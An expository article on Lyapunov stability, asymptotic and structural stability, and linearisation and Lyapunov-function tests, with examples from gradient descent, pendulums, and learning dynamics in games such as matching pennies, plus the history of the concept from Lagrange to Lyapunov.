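# Lyapunov stability of equilibria and its role in learning dynamics

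## What is an equilibrium, and what does it leave unsaid?

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for how the state changes over time. An equilibrium is a state that does not change under the rule. A pendulum is at an equilibrium both when it hangs straight down and when it stands exactly upright, but a light tap makes the hanging pendulum swing slightly and the upright one fall. Lyapunov stability, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is the standard way to make this difference precise.

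The difference matters for learning because learning rules are dynamical systems too. Gradient descent, the procedure behind most of machine learning, changes a model's parameters in small steps that lower a measure of error. Players in a repeated game adjust their strategies based on what earned them more. Both processes have equilibria, including some where a learner would almost never end up.

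### States, trajectories and rest

The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system completely for the purpose at hand, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum or the parameters of a model. In continuous time the rule is a differential equation, x′ = f(x), where x′ is the rate of change of x and f assigns a velocity to every state. In discrete time the rule is an update, xₙ₊₁ = g(xₙ), which the system applies repeatedly. A trajectory is the path from a given start, which is a curve in continuous time and a sequence of points in discrete time. If f is smooth, exactly one trajectory passes through each state, so trajectories never cross.

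Hunter's *Introduction to Dynamical Systems* (2011) defines an equilibrium of a differential equation x′ = f(x) as a state x̄ with f(x̄) = 0. The velocity at x̄ is zero, so a system that starts there stays there. For an update rule xₙ₊₁ = g(xₙ), the condition is g(x̄) = x̄, so an equilibrium is also called a "fixed point". Gradient descent, for example, uses the update xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇L(xₙ), where L is the loss (the measure of error), ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. Its fixed points are exactly the states where the gradient is zero, whatever the value of η. As η shrinks, its path approaches that of gradient flow, the differential equation x′ = −∇L(x), which has the same equilibria.

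Consider the loss L(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 for a single number x. Its graph has two valleys with a hump between them, and its gradient flow is

x′ = x − x³.

The right-hand side, x − x³, factors into x(1 − x)(1 + x), so the equilibria are −1, 0 and 1. All three satisfy "rate of change = 0", so telling them apart requires looking at nearby states. The lecture notes *Autonomous scalar problems* do this using the sign of x − x³. It is positive between 0 and 1 and negative above 1, so x moves towards 1 from either side. By symmetry, every trajectory that starts at a negative x approaches −1.

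A trajectory that starts at 0.01 is at about 0.03 after one unit of time, 0.20 after three, and 0.83 after five, and it is within a thousandth of 1 after eight. One that starts at 0.000000000001 takes about 23 units longer to get that close. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states whose trajectories converge to it. Here the basin of 1 is all the positive numbers, the basin of −1 is all the negative numbers, and the basin of 0 is the single point 0.

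The pendulum's state consists of two numbers, the angle θ from the hanging position and the angular velocity v. Without friction, and in units that make gravity and length drop out, the equations are θ′ = v and v′ = −sin θ. Both rates are zero when v = 0 and sin θ = 0, which gives the hanging position θ = 0 and the upright position θ = π. Without friction, a small push to the hanging pendulum starts a small swing that stays near the bottom but never settles there. Friction makes the swing die out. The upright pendulum falls after almost any push, with or without friction, and the notes *The Simple Pendulum* point out that it needs active control even to stay upright.

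### The Jacobian and its eigenvalues

We can't sketch the arrows of a system with a thousand variables, so we study a linear approximation near the equilibrium x̄. Let y = x − x̄ be a small deviation. Then y′ is approximately Ay, where A is the Jacobian at x̄, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th rate of change with respect to the j-th variable. With one variable, the Jacobian is a slope. For x − x³ the slope is 1 − 3x², which equals 1 at the equilibrium 0 and −2 at the equilibria 1 and −1. A small deviation from 0 therefore grows like eᵗ, and a small deviation from 1 or −1 shrinks like e⁻²ᵗ.

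Eigenvalues extend this reading to more variables. An eigenvector of A is a direction that A stretches, shrinks or reverses without turning it, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which A scales it. A deviation along that direction stays on the same line and changes like e to the power λt. Some matrices turn every direction, and their eigenvalues are complex numbers in pairs α ± βi. The deviation then rotates at β radians per unit of time while its size changes like e to the power αt, so the real part α is the rate of growth or decay.

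A pendulum with a little friction can be described by θ′ = v and v′ = −sin θ − 0.2v. At the hanging position, the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (−1, −0.2), and its eigenvalues are about −0.1 ± 0.995i. The imaginary part gives one full swing in roughly 6.3 units of time, and the real part implies that each swing is a little over half as wide as the one before. Without friction, the eigenvalues are ±i and the linearized motion is pure rotation.

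At the upright position the lower left entry changes sign. Without friction, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, with eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). A pendulum that leans to one side and is moving further that way falls. One that leans to one side and moves back towards the top at exactly the matching speed climbs ever more slowly and never falls, but the slightest error in that speed makes it fall. Friction changes the eigenvalues to about 0.9 and −1.1, so the pendulum still falls, but more slowly.

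In discrete time the corresponding matrix is the Jacobian of the update g. Each eigenvalue is the factor that multiplies a small deviation along its eigenvector at each step, so the deviation shrinks if the eigenvalue's absolute value is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Gradient descent on the two-valley loss with η = 0.1 multiplies a small deviation by 1.1 per step at the equilibrium 0, and by 0.8 at −1 and 1. Hunter warns that the linear approximation can mislead when it predicts neither growth nor decay, which is what it predicts for the hanging pendulum without friction.

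### Equilibrium in games

In game theory, an equilibrium at first seems to involve no motion. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, describes a finite game by its players, a finite set of pure strategies (the available actions) for each player, and a payoff function for each player that depends on what everyone does. Machine learning papers often use costs, which are payoffs with the sign reversed. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and the payoff from mixed strategies is the expected payoff.

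A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Nash shows that a profile is an equilibrium exactly when each player puts positive probability only on pure strategies that are best against what the others do. A player who randomises at a Nash equilibrium must therefore be indifferent among all the pure strategies in the mix. A Nash equilibrium is strict if every unilateral change makes the player who changes worse off. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because a player who shifts some probability between equally good pure strategies loses nothing.

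One of Nash's examples is a coordination game. Two players choose between two actions, and each gets 1 if the choices match and −10 if they do not. Both outcomes in which the choices match are strict Nash equilibria. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses by tossing a fair coin. Both actions then earn an average of −4.5, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. For any pair of definite choices, the loser would gain by switching, so none is a Nash equilibrium. If player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, then player 1's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and player 2's is the negative of that. Player 1 is indifferent only at q = ½ and player 2 only at p = ½, so the only Nash equilibrium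 is mixed, with each player showing heads with probability ½.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium. His 1950 proof, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, relied on an abstract fixed-point theorem, but his 1951 proof uses an explicit update rule, T. For each pure strategy, T computes how much better the player would do with it than with the current mix, counting losses as zero. It adds this gain to the strategy's probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that T leaves at least one strategy profile unchanged. The unchanged profiles are exactly the game's Nash equilibria, so a Nash equilibrium is also an equilibrium in the sense of dynamical systems.

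### What learning adds

A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. This definition doesn't specify how players adjust their strategies over time, so it doesn't determine whether players who start elsewhere will reach the equilibrium, or whether they will return to it after a small error.

Suppose that both players in the coordination game follow replicator dynamics, a rule under which an action's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average, and that both start with the same probability p of the first action. The first action's payoff then exceeds the second's by 11(2p − 1), and the rule becomes p′ = 11p(1 − p)(2p − 1). With x = 2p − 1, this is x′ = 5.5(x − x³), the equation of the two valleys run five and a half times as fast. The pair of fair coins, at x = 0, is a Nash equilibrium, but if both players lean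 towards the same action by even one part in a million, they move away from the coins and converge to that action. Players whose errors cancel exactly, one at p and the other at 1 − p, do return to the coins, much like the pendulum with exactly the right speed.

Matching pennies goes wrong differently, because the pressure to correct an error keeps changing direction. If player 2 shows heads slightly too often, player 1 does better with heads, which gives player 2 a reason to prefer tails, and then player 1 has a reason to prefer tails too. Nash used the map T only in a proof, but it can also be tried as a learning rule. From p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, four applications lead to p ≈ 0.32 and q = 0.5, on the other side of the Nash equilibrium and nearly twice as far away. At the equilibrium, where both coins are fair, the Jacobian of T has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and eigenvalues 1 ± i, so each step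 rotates a small deviation by 45 degrees and multiplies its size by about 1.41. The Nash equilibrium is this rule's only equilibrium, but play that starts near it moves away.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the continuous-time relative of this rule also cycles in some games. They add that, after decades of proposals, nobody knows a rule that players can compute efficiently at every profile and that converges to a Nash equilibrium in all games from all starting points. They open the paper with the usual defence of Nash equilibrium, that players "will eventually get there" however hard it is to compute, and observe that this defence turns a question about computation into one about dynamics.

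Nash considered the dynamics in a section of his doctoral thesis that the 1951 paper left out, which the historian of economics Nicola Giocoli describes in *Nash Equilibrium* (2004). In Nash's "mass-action" interpretation, large populations play the game repeatedly, and the participants need no great powers of reasoning, only experience of which strategies do well. Nash concluded that average behaviour in the populations forms a Nash equilibrium. But he assumed, among other things, that each pure strategy is already used with a stable average frequency. His argument therefore shows that if behaviour settles and participants have learned the payoffs, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, but not that behaviour settles.

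The published paper touches on the same concern. In one example, two players both get 1 if each picks the first action and 0 otherwise. Both picking the second action is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. Nash calls it "an example of instability" without defining the word. The label makes sense because the first action is strictly better if there is any chance that the other player picks it.

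How much it matters whether players can find and sustain a Nash equilibrium depends on whether the concept is used as advice or as prediction, a distinction Holt and Roth (2004) draw in *The Nash equilibrium*. Advice to all players that is not a Nash equilibrium is bad advice for at least one of them, whatever the dynamics. *evolution and the low road to nash*, a LessWrong post, studies simple adaptive agents and accepts in the comments that their failure to converge is no compelling argument about what highly rational players do or should do. Under strong enough assumptions about what they know of one another, highly rational players can deduce a Nash equilibrium without learning, though it remains unclear which one they would choose when there are several. The question matters more for prediction. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, hold that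 a Nash equilibrium players can neither find nor sustain is unlikely to have practical relevance.

Holt and Roth report that people in laboratory experiments converge quickly to the Nash equilibrium in some games, while in others it remains a poor predictor of their behavior. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, people's choices were farther from the Nash equilibrium in the version of the game where that equilibrium was unstable.

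## What do Lyapunov stability and asymptotic stability mean?

A light tap leaves the hanging pendulum near the bottom but topples the upright one. To define this difference, we must state how small the tap is and how far the state may then move. Let x̄ be an equilibrium of x′ = f(x), and let |x − x̄| be the distance from a state x to the equilibrium.

The equilibrium x̄ is Lyapunov stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory with |x(0) − x̄| < δ satisfies |x(t) − x̄| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

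An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for any distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that a system that starts within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. *Underactuated Robotics*, a text on controlling robots, describes this as starting in a ball of radius δ around the equilibrium and staying in a ball of radius ε.

Lyapunov stability requires a δ for every tolerance ε, and δ may depend on ε. If a single large ε were enough, the equilibrium of x′ = x − x³ at 0, which lies between stable equilibria at ±1, would count as stable, because trajectories that start near 0 never get further than 1 from it. But it fails the definition at ε = 0.5, because every trajectory that starts anywhere other than 0 eventually leaves that range.

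Often δ has to be smaller than ε. Rosales (2020), in *Answers to P-Set # 04, 18.385j/2.036j*, a set of worked solutions for an MIT course, considers x′ = 2y, y′ = −3x. The quantity 3x² + 2y² is constant along each trajectory, so the state moves around an ellipse that is taller than it is wide. A trajectory that starts at distance d to the right of the origin is about 1.22d from the origin when it crosses the vertical axis, and no trajectory's distance grows by a larger factor. Starting within 0.08 of the origin therefore guarantees that the state stays within 0.1, but starting within 0.1 does not.

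The requirement "for all t" matters because, in any smooth system, a trajectory that starts close enough to an equilibrium stays close for any fixed length of time, even if the equilibrium is unstable. For example, the two-valley trajectory that starts a trillionth above the unstable equilibrium at 0 is still within a thousandth of it after 20 units of time. Hatvani (2019), in *Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability*, says the main difficulty of the subject is having to compare trajectories over an infinite time, which no numerical simulation covers.

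An equilibrium that is not Lyapunov stable is unstable, even if some nearby starts return to it. The upright pendulum is unstable, although a pendulum that starts near the top with exactly the right speed climbs back to it. Rosales uses "repeller" only for an equilibrium that every nearby start moves away from, such as 0 in the two-valley system.

### Converging as well as staying near

An equilibrium x̄ is attracting if, for some distance b > 0, every trajectory that starts within b of x̄ converges to x̄ as t grows. It is asymptotically stable if it is both Lyapunov stable and attracting. An equilibrium that is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable is neutrally stable. The hanging pendulum is asymptotically stable with friction and neutrally stable without it.

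Asymptotic stability is a local property, and the distance b may be tiny. Rosales discusses a system, nicknamed the "two-eyed monster", in which trajectories inside a closed loop spiral into the equilibrium at (−2, −1), but those outside the loop never converge to it. An equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and every trajectory converges to it. It must then be the only equilibrium, because a system that starts at another one stays there. The origin is globally asymptotically stable for x′ = −x, but the bottom of a valley in the two-valley system and the hanging position of a pendulum with friction are not, because those systems have other equilibria.

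Asymptotic stability does not determine how fast the state converges. An asymptotically stable equilibrium is exponentially stable if small deviations from it shrink at least as fast as e⁻ᵅᵗ for some α > 0. The two valley bottoms are exponentially stable, and a small deviation there shrinks tenfold about every 1.15 units of time. One of Rosales's examples contains the equation y′ = −|y|y, which is gradient flow on the loss |y|³/3. Its solution is y(t) = y₀/(1 + |y₀|t). From 0.1 it takes 90 units of time to reach 0.01 and 990 to reach 0.001, and each further factor of ten takes about ten times as long as the last. The origin is asymptotically stable, but a learner that stops after a reasonable time may still be some distance from it.

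The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Lyapunov stability* notes that, in a space of finitely many variables, the choice of norm does not affect whether an equilibrium meets these definitions. Rescaling a model's parameters, with the dynamics rewritten to match, changes the size of δ but not whether a suitable δ exists.

For an update rule xₙ₊₁ = g(xₙ), the same definitions apply, with the step number n in place of t. An equilibrium is stable if for every ε there is a δ such that a trajectory starting within δ of it stays within ε at every step. It is exponentially stable if small deviations eventually shrink at least as fast as they would if multiplied by some fixed factor below 1 at each step. With η = 0.1, gradient descent near a valley bottom leaves roughly one percent of a small deviation after 20 steps. A discrete trajectory can also jump across an equilibrium, which a continuous one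 on a line cannot do. Under the update x → −x/2, the state changes sides at every step and still converges to 0. Under x → −x, it alternates forever between two points at the same distance from 0, so 0 is neutrally stable.

### Neither property implies the other

Asymptotic stability requires both that trajectories starting close enough to an equilibrium stay near it, which is Lyapunov stability, and that nearby trajectories converge to it. A system can satisfy either condition without the other.

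The origin of the undamped oscillator x′ = y, y′ = −x is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. The rate of change of x² + y² is 2xy − 2xy = 0, so each trajectory stays at a constant distance from the origin, and the definition of stability holds with δ = ε for any ε. Every trajectory other than the one at rest is a circle around the origin, so it never converges to it.

For attraction without stability, describe the state by its distance r from the origin and its angle θ, and let

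r′ = r(1 − r), θ′ = 1 − cos θ.

Rosales analyzes a version with r² instead of r in the bracket, which changes only how quickly r approaches 1. Apart from the origin, the only equilibrium is the point r = 1, θ = 0. The radius tends to 1 from any positive starting value. The angle never decreases, because cos θ is at most 1, and it stops only at θ = 0 or θ = 2π, which are the same angle. So every trajectory that starts away from the origin converges to the equilibrium at r = 1, θ = 0.

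A state that starts on the circle at a slight positive angle has to go all the way around to return to the equilibrium, because its angle can only grow. On the way, it passes the opposite side of the circle, at distance 2 from the equilibrium. This happens however small the starting angle is, so no δ works for ε = 1, and the equilibrium is unstable. A state that starts at a slight negative angle moves directly toward the equilibrium.

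The trip around the circle also takes longer the closer it starts to the equilibrium. The time from angle θ₀ to the far side is cot(θ₀/2), which is about 200 for θ₀ = 0.01 and about 2,000 for θ₀ = 0.001. Every trajectory returns eventually, but no single waiting time is long enough for all starting points near the equilibrium. The lecture notes *Stability and attractors* prove that an equilibrium is both stable and attracting if and only if it has a ball around it such that, for any chosen distance, there is a single time after which every trajectory starting in the ball stays within that distance of the equilibrium.

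An equilibrium of a differential equation on a line can't behave like this, because a converging trajectory on a line can't reverse direction. The example needs a space where the state can travel in a loop. If small pushes keep coming, each one that leaves the state at a positive angle sends it on another lap, so an observer would see repeated laps even though every trajectory converges when left undisturbed.

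### Cycles and lines of equilibria

Some systems settle into a motion and never come to rest. To describe them, we can extend the definitions from a point to a set of states, with distance measured to the nearest point of the set. The set must be invariant, meaning that trajectories that start in it stay in it. It is Lyapunov stable if trajectories that start close enough to it remain as close as required, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it.

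*Stability and attractors* gives the example r′ = r(1 − r²), θ′ = 1. The only equilibrium is the origin, which is unstable. Every other trajectory approaches the circle r = 1 and keeps going round it, so the circle is asymptotically stable even though it contains no equilibrium.

An unstable equilibrium need not send the system far away. The two-eyed monster has another equilibrium at the origin, with eigenvalues 0.1 ± 0.7i, so nearby trajectories move away from it. Rosales remarks that trajectories seem to approach the origin in a large-scale plot, but a closer plot shows them approaching a small stable cycle around it.

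Stability of a cycle is a weaker property than stability of the motion along it. Two frictionless pendulums released from 0.50 and 0.51 radians trace almost the same loop in the plane of angle and speed, but the wider swing takes slightly longer. After roughly 800 swings they are moving in opposite directions. Each loop is stable as a set, but neither motion is stable when one compares positions at the same moment. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, a periodic motion of a system whose rule does not change with time is never asymptotically stable in this moment-by-moment sense. This is because a second copy started a little further along the same cycle stays ahead forever.

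Equilibria can also form a continuum. Take gradient flow on the loss L(x, y) = x²/2, which ignores y altogether:

x′ = −x, y′ = 0.

Every point with x = 0 is an equilibrium. If a push moves the state from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), it then converges to (0, 0.1), near its original position but not at it. Each of these equilibria is neutrally stable, but the line as a whole is asymptotically stable.

No point on a continuum of equilibria can be asymptotically stable. Every ball around the point contains other equilibria, and a system that starts at one of them stays there instead of converging to the point. When a loss has a continuum of equally good solutions, the most one can hope for is that each solution is Lyapunov stable and that nearby trajectories converge to the set of solutions. Lyapunov stability can also fail on a continuum. For x′ = xy, y′ = 0, every point with x = 0 is an equilibrium,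 but those with y < 0 are stable and those with y ≥ 0 are unstable.

### The same equilibrium under different dynamics

Stability refines the notion of equilibrium, since only some equilibria are stable. Of the three equilibria of x′ = x − x³, −1 and 1 are stable and 0 is unstable. In the coordination game under replicator dynamics, the equilibrium in which both players flip fair coins is unstable. Sometimes no equilibrium is stable, as with Nash's map T in matching pennies, so the existence of a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee that a stable one exists.

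Whether an equilibrium is stable depends on the dynamics as well as on the point. Gradient ascent on the two-valley loss, x′ = x³ − x, has the same equilibria as gradient descent, but under ascent 0 is asymptotically stable while −1 and 1 are unstable. Some refinements of Nash equilibrium use only the payoffs, but whether a Nash equilibrium is Lyapunov stable also depends on the rule by which players adjust their strategies.

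A small change to the rule can affect stability as much as reversing it. *Structural stability and bifurcation* adds a term to the oscillator, which in the notation above gives x′ = y + μx, y′ = −x + μy. The distance r from the origin then satisfies r′ = μr. With μ = −0.01 it halves about every 69 units of time, and with μ = 0.01 it doubles in the same time. The origin is an equilibrium for every μ, but it is neutrally stable only when μ = 0.

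A system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations leave the overall pattern of trajectories intact. Lyapunov stability concerns errors in the state rather than in f. More precisely, structural stability requires that, for any sufficiently small change to f and its first derivatives, some continuous, reversible deformation of the state space carries the old trajectories onto the new ones and preserves their direction. The oscillator is not structurally stable, because a small change to f can turn its closed circles into spirals, and no such deformation carries circles onto spirals.

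A system can be structurally stable and still have unstable equilibria. Adding a constant 0.1 to the two-valley equation moves the equilibria to about −0.95, −0.10 and 1.05, and the middle one is still unstable. The same pattern holds for any constant smaller in size than about 0.385. At that size the middle equilibrium merges with one of the others, and beyond it both disappear.

Neutral stability is therefore the most delicate finding for a learning rule. An exponentially stable equilibrium survives a sufficiently small error in the model of the learner, though it may shift a little. With such an error, a neutrally stable equilibrium like the oscillator's may start to attract or repel. How much this matters depends on which errors are possible. Pugh and Peixoto (2008), in *Structural stability*, describe a flow that rotates a sphere about its axis. This flow is structurally stable among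 smooth flows that preserve area, but not among all smooth flows. Similarly, if the setting rules out any term like μx, circling can be a robust prediction.

The idea of structural stability dates from 1937, when Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced what they called "rough" systems. Pugh and Peixoto credit the present name to an English translation that Solomon Lefschetz directed in 1949. Andronov and Pontryagin found that a system on a disc in the plane is structurally stable only if no eigenvalue at any equilibrium has zero real part and its cycles and saddles meet similar conditions. Structurally stable systems are typical on the disc, and some mathematicians hoped that they would describe essentially all physical processes. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Rough system*, that hope failed because in three or more dimensions there are systems that no structurally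 stable one approximates, and because most chaotic systems that arise in applications are not structurally stable.

### Lyapunov's thesis and the question behind it

The definitions grew out of mechanics. In 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange stated that a system that conserves energy is stable at an equilibrium where its potential energy has a minimum. After a small displacement from equilibrium, he wrote, the system "will tend to return to it by itself while making infinitely small oscillations" (translated in Leine, 2009, *The historical development of classical stability concepts*). Without friction the oscillations never die out, so Lagrange described what is now called Lyapunov stability, not asymptotic stability.

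Lagrange's proof approximated the potential energy by its second-order terms, so it did not cover minima that depend on higher-order terms. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet gave a general argument in 1846, which can be illustrated by a ball rolling without friction in a bowl. To get a given distance from the bottom, the ball has to climb to at least some height, which takes a certain amount of energy. If its total energy, kinetic plus potential, starts below that amount, it can never get that far.

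In 1882, according to Hatvani, Pafnuty Chebyshev set his student Aleksandr Lyapunov a problem about the shapes that a rotating mass of liquid can take. After several unsuccessful attempts, Lyapunov turned to the question of whether the known ellipsoidal shapes are stable. His master's thesis on this question, which appeared in French as Liapounoff (1904), *Sur la stabilité des figures ellipsoidales d'équilibre d'un liquide*, starts from a generalisation of Lagrange's principle. His doctoral thesis, *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion*, followed in 1892.

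According to Hatvani, there was no real theory of stability until then, only results about particular mechanical systems, with no exact definition of stability. Leine mentions a partial exception, a concept of stability for orbits that Nikolai Zhukovskii introduced in 1882. Zhukovskii was later one of the referees of Lyapunov's doctoral thesis.

Lyapunov's own definition is slightly more general than the modern one. He called a motion stable with respect to chosen quantities that depend on the state if limiting the initial disturbance can keep each quantity within any given bound. A swinging frictionless pendulum is stable with respect to the width of its swing but not its position. Lyapunov also introduced asymptotic stability, with damped mechanical systems in mind.

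The work was slow to reach readers outside Russia. A French translation came out in 1907, and Leine dates its full recognition in the West to the 1960s, when control theory emerged. Loria and Panteley (2017), in *Stability, as told by its developers*, complain that confusion about the basic concepts has since grown, partly because authors cite one another instead of the originals. Some of the names are also misleading. "Lagrange stability", for example, now means only that trajectories remain bounded, a usage Leine traces to a misreading by Henri Poincaré. The trajectories that leave the hump of the two-valley system are stable in that sense.

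The thesis also generalized Dirichlet's proof. Lyapunov saw that the proof needs only a quantity that behaves like energy, so it works outside mechanics too, for any differential equation where one can find such a quantity, now called a Lyapunov function.

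## How is asymptotic stability tested?

Asymptotic stability depends on how every trajectory that starts near an equilibrium behaves over infinite time, and most differential equations have no formula for their trajectories. Lyapunov's thesis gives two ways to establish asymptotic stability without solving the equation. Linearisation uses only the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the equilibrium, and the direct method uses a Lyapunov function.

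### Linearisation

An equilibrium of x′ = f(x) is exponentially stable, and therefore asymptotically stable, if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of f at the equilibrium has a negative real part. It is unstable if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. For an update rule xₙ₊₁ = g(xₙ), an equilibrium is exponentially stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of g there has modulus below 1, and unstable if any eigenvalue has modulus above 1. The modulus of α + βi is √(α² + β²).

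Near an equilibrium, the linear approximation y′ = Ay, where y is the deviation and A the Jacobian, omits a remainder that is at most a constant times |y|² for smooth f. Halving y halves the linear part but quarters this bound, so the linear part dominates for small y if it makes deviations shrink or grow at a definite rate. Korda (2026) notes in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that the linear approximation determines whether the equilibrium is asymptotically stable whenever no eigenvalue of A has real part zero.

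For two variables, the eigenvalue test needs only the trace and determinant of A. If A has rows (a, b) and (c, d), its trace is τ = a + d and its determinant is Δ = ad − bc. The eigenvalues are the roots of λ² − τλ + Δ = 0, so they add up to τ and multiply to Δ. Both have negative real parts exactly when τ < 0 and Δ > 0. If Δ is negative, they are real numbers of opposite sign, and the equilibrium is a strict saddle. If Δ is positive, they are either real with the same sign or a complex pair with real part τ/2, and in both cases their real parts have the same sign as τ. For the hanging pendulum with friction, A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, −0.2), so τ = −0.2 and Δ = 1, and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. For the upright pendulum, the lower left entry is 1 instead of −1, so Δ = −1 and the equilibrium is a strict saddle.

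In discrete time, both eigenvalues of a 2×2 Jacobian have modulus below 1 exactly when its trace τ and determinant Δ satisfy Δ < 1 and |τ| < 1 + Δ. The Jacobian of Nash's map T at the fair coins has τ = 2 and Δ = 2, so it fails the first condition.

An equilibrium can pass the continuous-time test but fail the discrete-time test when a computer follows the equation in steps. The update x → x + ηf(x) multiplies a deviation along an eigenvector by 1 + ηλ, which can have modulus above 1 even when λ has a negative real part. For example, the damped oscillator x′ = v, v′ = −x − v describes a weight on a spring with friction. Its Jacobian has τ = −1 and Δ = 1, so the origin is asymptotically stable in continuous time. With steps of size η, the determinant of the update is 1 − η + η², so the origin is asymptotically stable only for η < 1. At η = 1, a state that starts at (1, 0) returns there after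 six steps, and with larger steps it spirals outwards.

If the largest real part of the eigenvalues is zero, the linear approximation does not determine whether the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. For example, x′ = −x³ and x′ = x³ have the same linear approximation at 0, x′ = 0. A trajectory of x′ = −x³ that starts at 0.1 approaches 0 and reaches 0.01 after 4,950 units of time, while a trajectory of x′ = x³ from the same point goes to infinity within 50. Adding −x(x² + y²) and −y(x² + y²) to the two equations of the undamped oscillator makes every trajectory spiral into the origin. Adding the same terms with a plus sign makes every trajectory spiral out, although the eigenvalues are ±i in both cases. An equilibrium on a line of equilibria always has an eigenvalue 0, because the velocity is zero everywhere on the line.

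Linearisation also does not show how far from the equilibrium its conclusion holds. The right-hand side of x′ = −x + kx³ has slope −1 at 0 for every k, but for positive k the basin of attraction of 0 extends only to ±1/√k. With k = 10,000, a push of 0.011 from 0 sends the state to infinity.

### Lyapunov's direct method

Let V be a function with continuous first derivatives on a region around the equilibrium x̄, with V(x̄) = 0 and V(x) > 0 at every other point of the region. Along a trajectory V changes at the rate

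V′ = ∇V · f,

which is the sum, over the variables, of the derivative of V with respect to each variable times that variable's rate of change. Lyapunov's theorem has two parts. If V′ ≤ 0 throughout the region, x̄ is Lyapunov stable. If V′ < 0 at every point of the region other than x̄, it is asymptotically stable. V′ depends only on the current state, so one can check its sign without knowing a single trajectory. For an update rule g, the change per step, V(g(x)) − V(x), takes the place of V′.

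The proof uses the level sets of V, the sets of points where V has a given value. With two variables and close to x̄, they are usually closed curves around x̄, like contour lines around the bottom of a valley. Given a distance ε, V is continuous and positive on the sphere of radius ε around x̄, so it has a smallest value m > 0 there. V is near zero close to x̄, so there is a distance δ within which V is below m. A trajectory that starts within δ can never reach the sphere, because V would have to rise to m or more on the way. This is Dirichlet's argument about the ball in the bowl, with V in place of the energy.

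Now suppose V′ < 0 away from x̄. V falls along the trajectory and approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay outside some small ball around x̄ in which V is below c. In the shell between this ball and the sphere of radius ε, V′ is at most some negative number −k. V would then fall by at least k per unit of time and eventually drop below c, a contradiction. So V tends to 0, and because V is zero only at x̄, the state converges to x̄.

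### The damped oscillator and LaSalle's principle

Linearisation has already shown that the origin is asymptotically stable for the damped oscillator x′ = v, v′ = −x − v, so this system is a good example for comparing Lyapunov functions. The obvious candidate is the energy E = (x² + v²)/2, which changes at the rate xv + v(−x − v) = −v². This rate is never positive, so the origin is Lyapunov stable. But the rate is zero whenever v = 0, which happens at every turning point of the swing, so the theorem does not establish asymptotic stability.

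LaSalle's invariance principle can prove convergence even when V′ is zero at some points away from the equilibrium. If a trajectory stays in a bounded closed region where V′ ≤ 0, it converges to the largest invariant set contained in the part of that region where V′ = 0. For the oscillator, V′ = 0 on the line v = 0. At any point of that line other than the origin, v′ = −x is not zero, so the trajectory leaves the line at once. The only invariant set on the line is therefore the origin, and every trajectory converges to it. Barbashin and Krasovskii published a special case of the principle in 1952, Krasovskii the general result in 1959, and LaSalle the same result independently in 1960. The principle assumes that the rule does not change with time, so it does not directly cover a learner whose step size shrinks during training.

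A different Lyapunov function makes the principle unnecessary. For a linear system x′ = Ax, try V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. Its rate of change is xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. To make V fall at the rate |x|², P has to satisfy the Lyapunov equation

AᵀP + PA = −I,

where I is the identity matrix. For the damped oscillator, let P have rows (a, b) and (b, c). The Lyapunov equation becomes −2b = −1, a − b − c = 0 and 2(b − c) = −1, so b = 0.5, c = 1 and a = 1.5. The result is

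V = 1.5x² + xv + v²,

which equals 1.25x² + (v + x/2)² and is therefore positive everywhere except at the origin. Its rate of change is (3x + v)v + (x + 2v)(−x − v) = −x² − v², so the origin is asymptotically stable.

The level sets of the energy are circles and the energy never increases, so the distance to the origin never increases, and δ = ε is enough in the definition of stability. This does not follow from V, whose level sets are tilted ellipses, but V gives a guaranteed rate of convergence, which the energy does not. V lies between 0.69 and 1.81 times the squared distance and falls at a rate equal to the squared distance, so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.55t). The guaranteed rate for the distance is therefore about e^(−0.28t), while the eigenvalues give the true rate, e^(−0.5t).

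If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the Lyapunov equation has exactly one solution P, and V = xᵀPx is positive away from the origin. This also proves the linearisation test. Near an equilibrium of a nonlinear system with Jacobian A, the same V, evaluated at the displacement y from the equilibrium, falls at the rate |y|², apart from an error of order |y|³ from the nonlinear terms. Close enough to the equilibrium, this error is smaller than |y|², so V is a Lyapunov function there.

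### What a Lyapunov function adds to the eigenvalues

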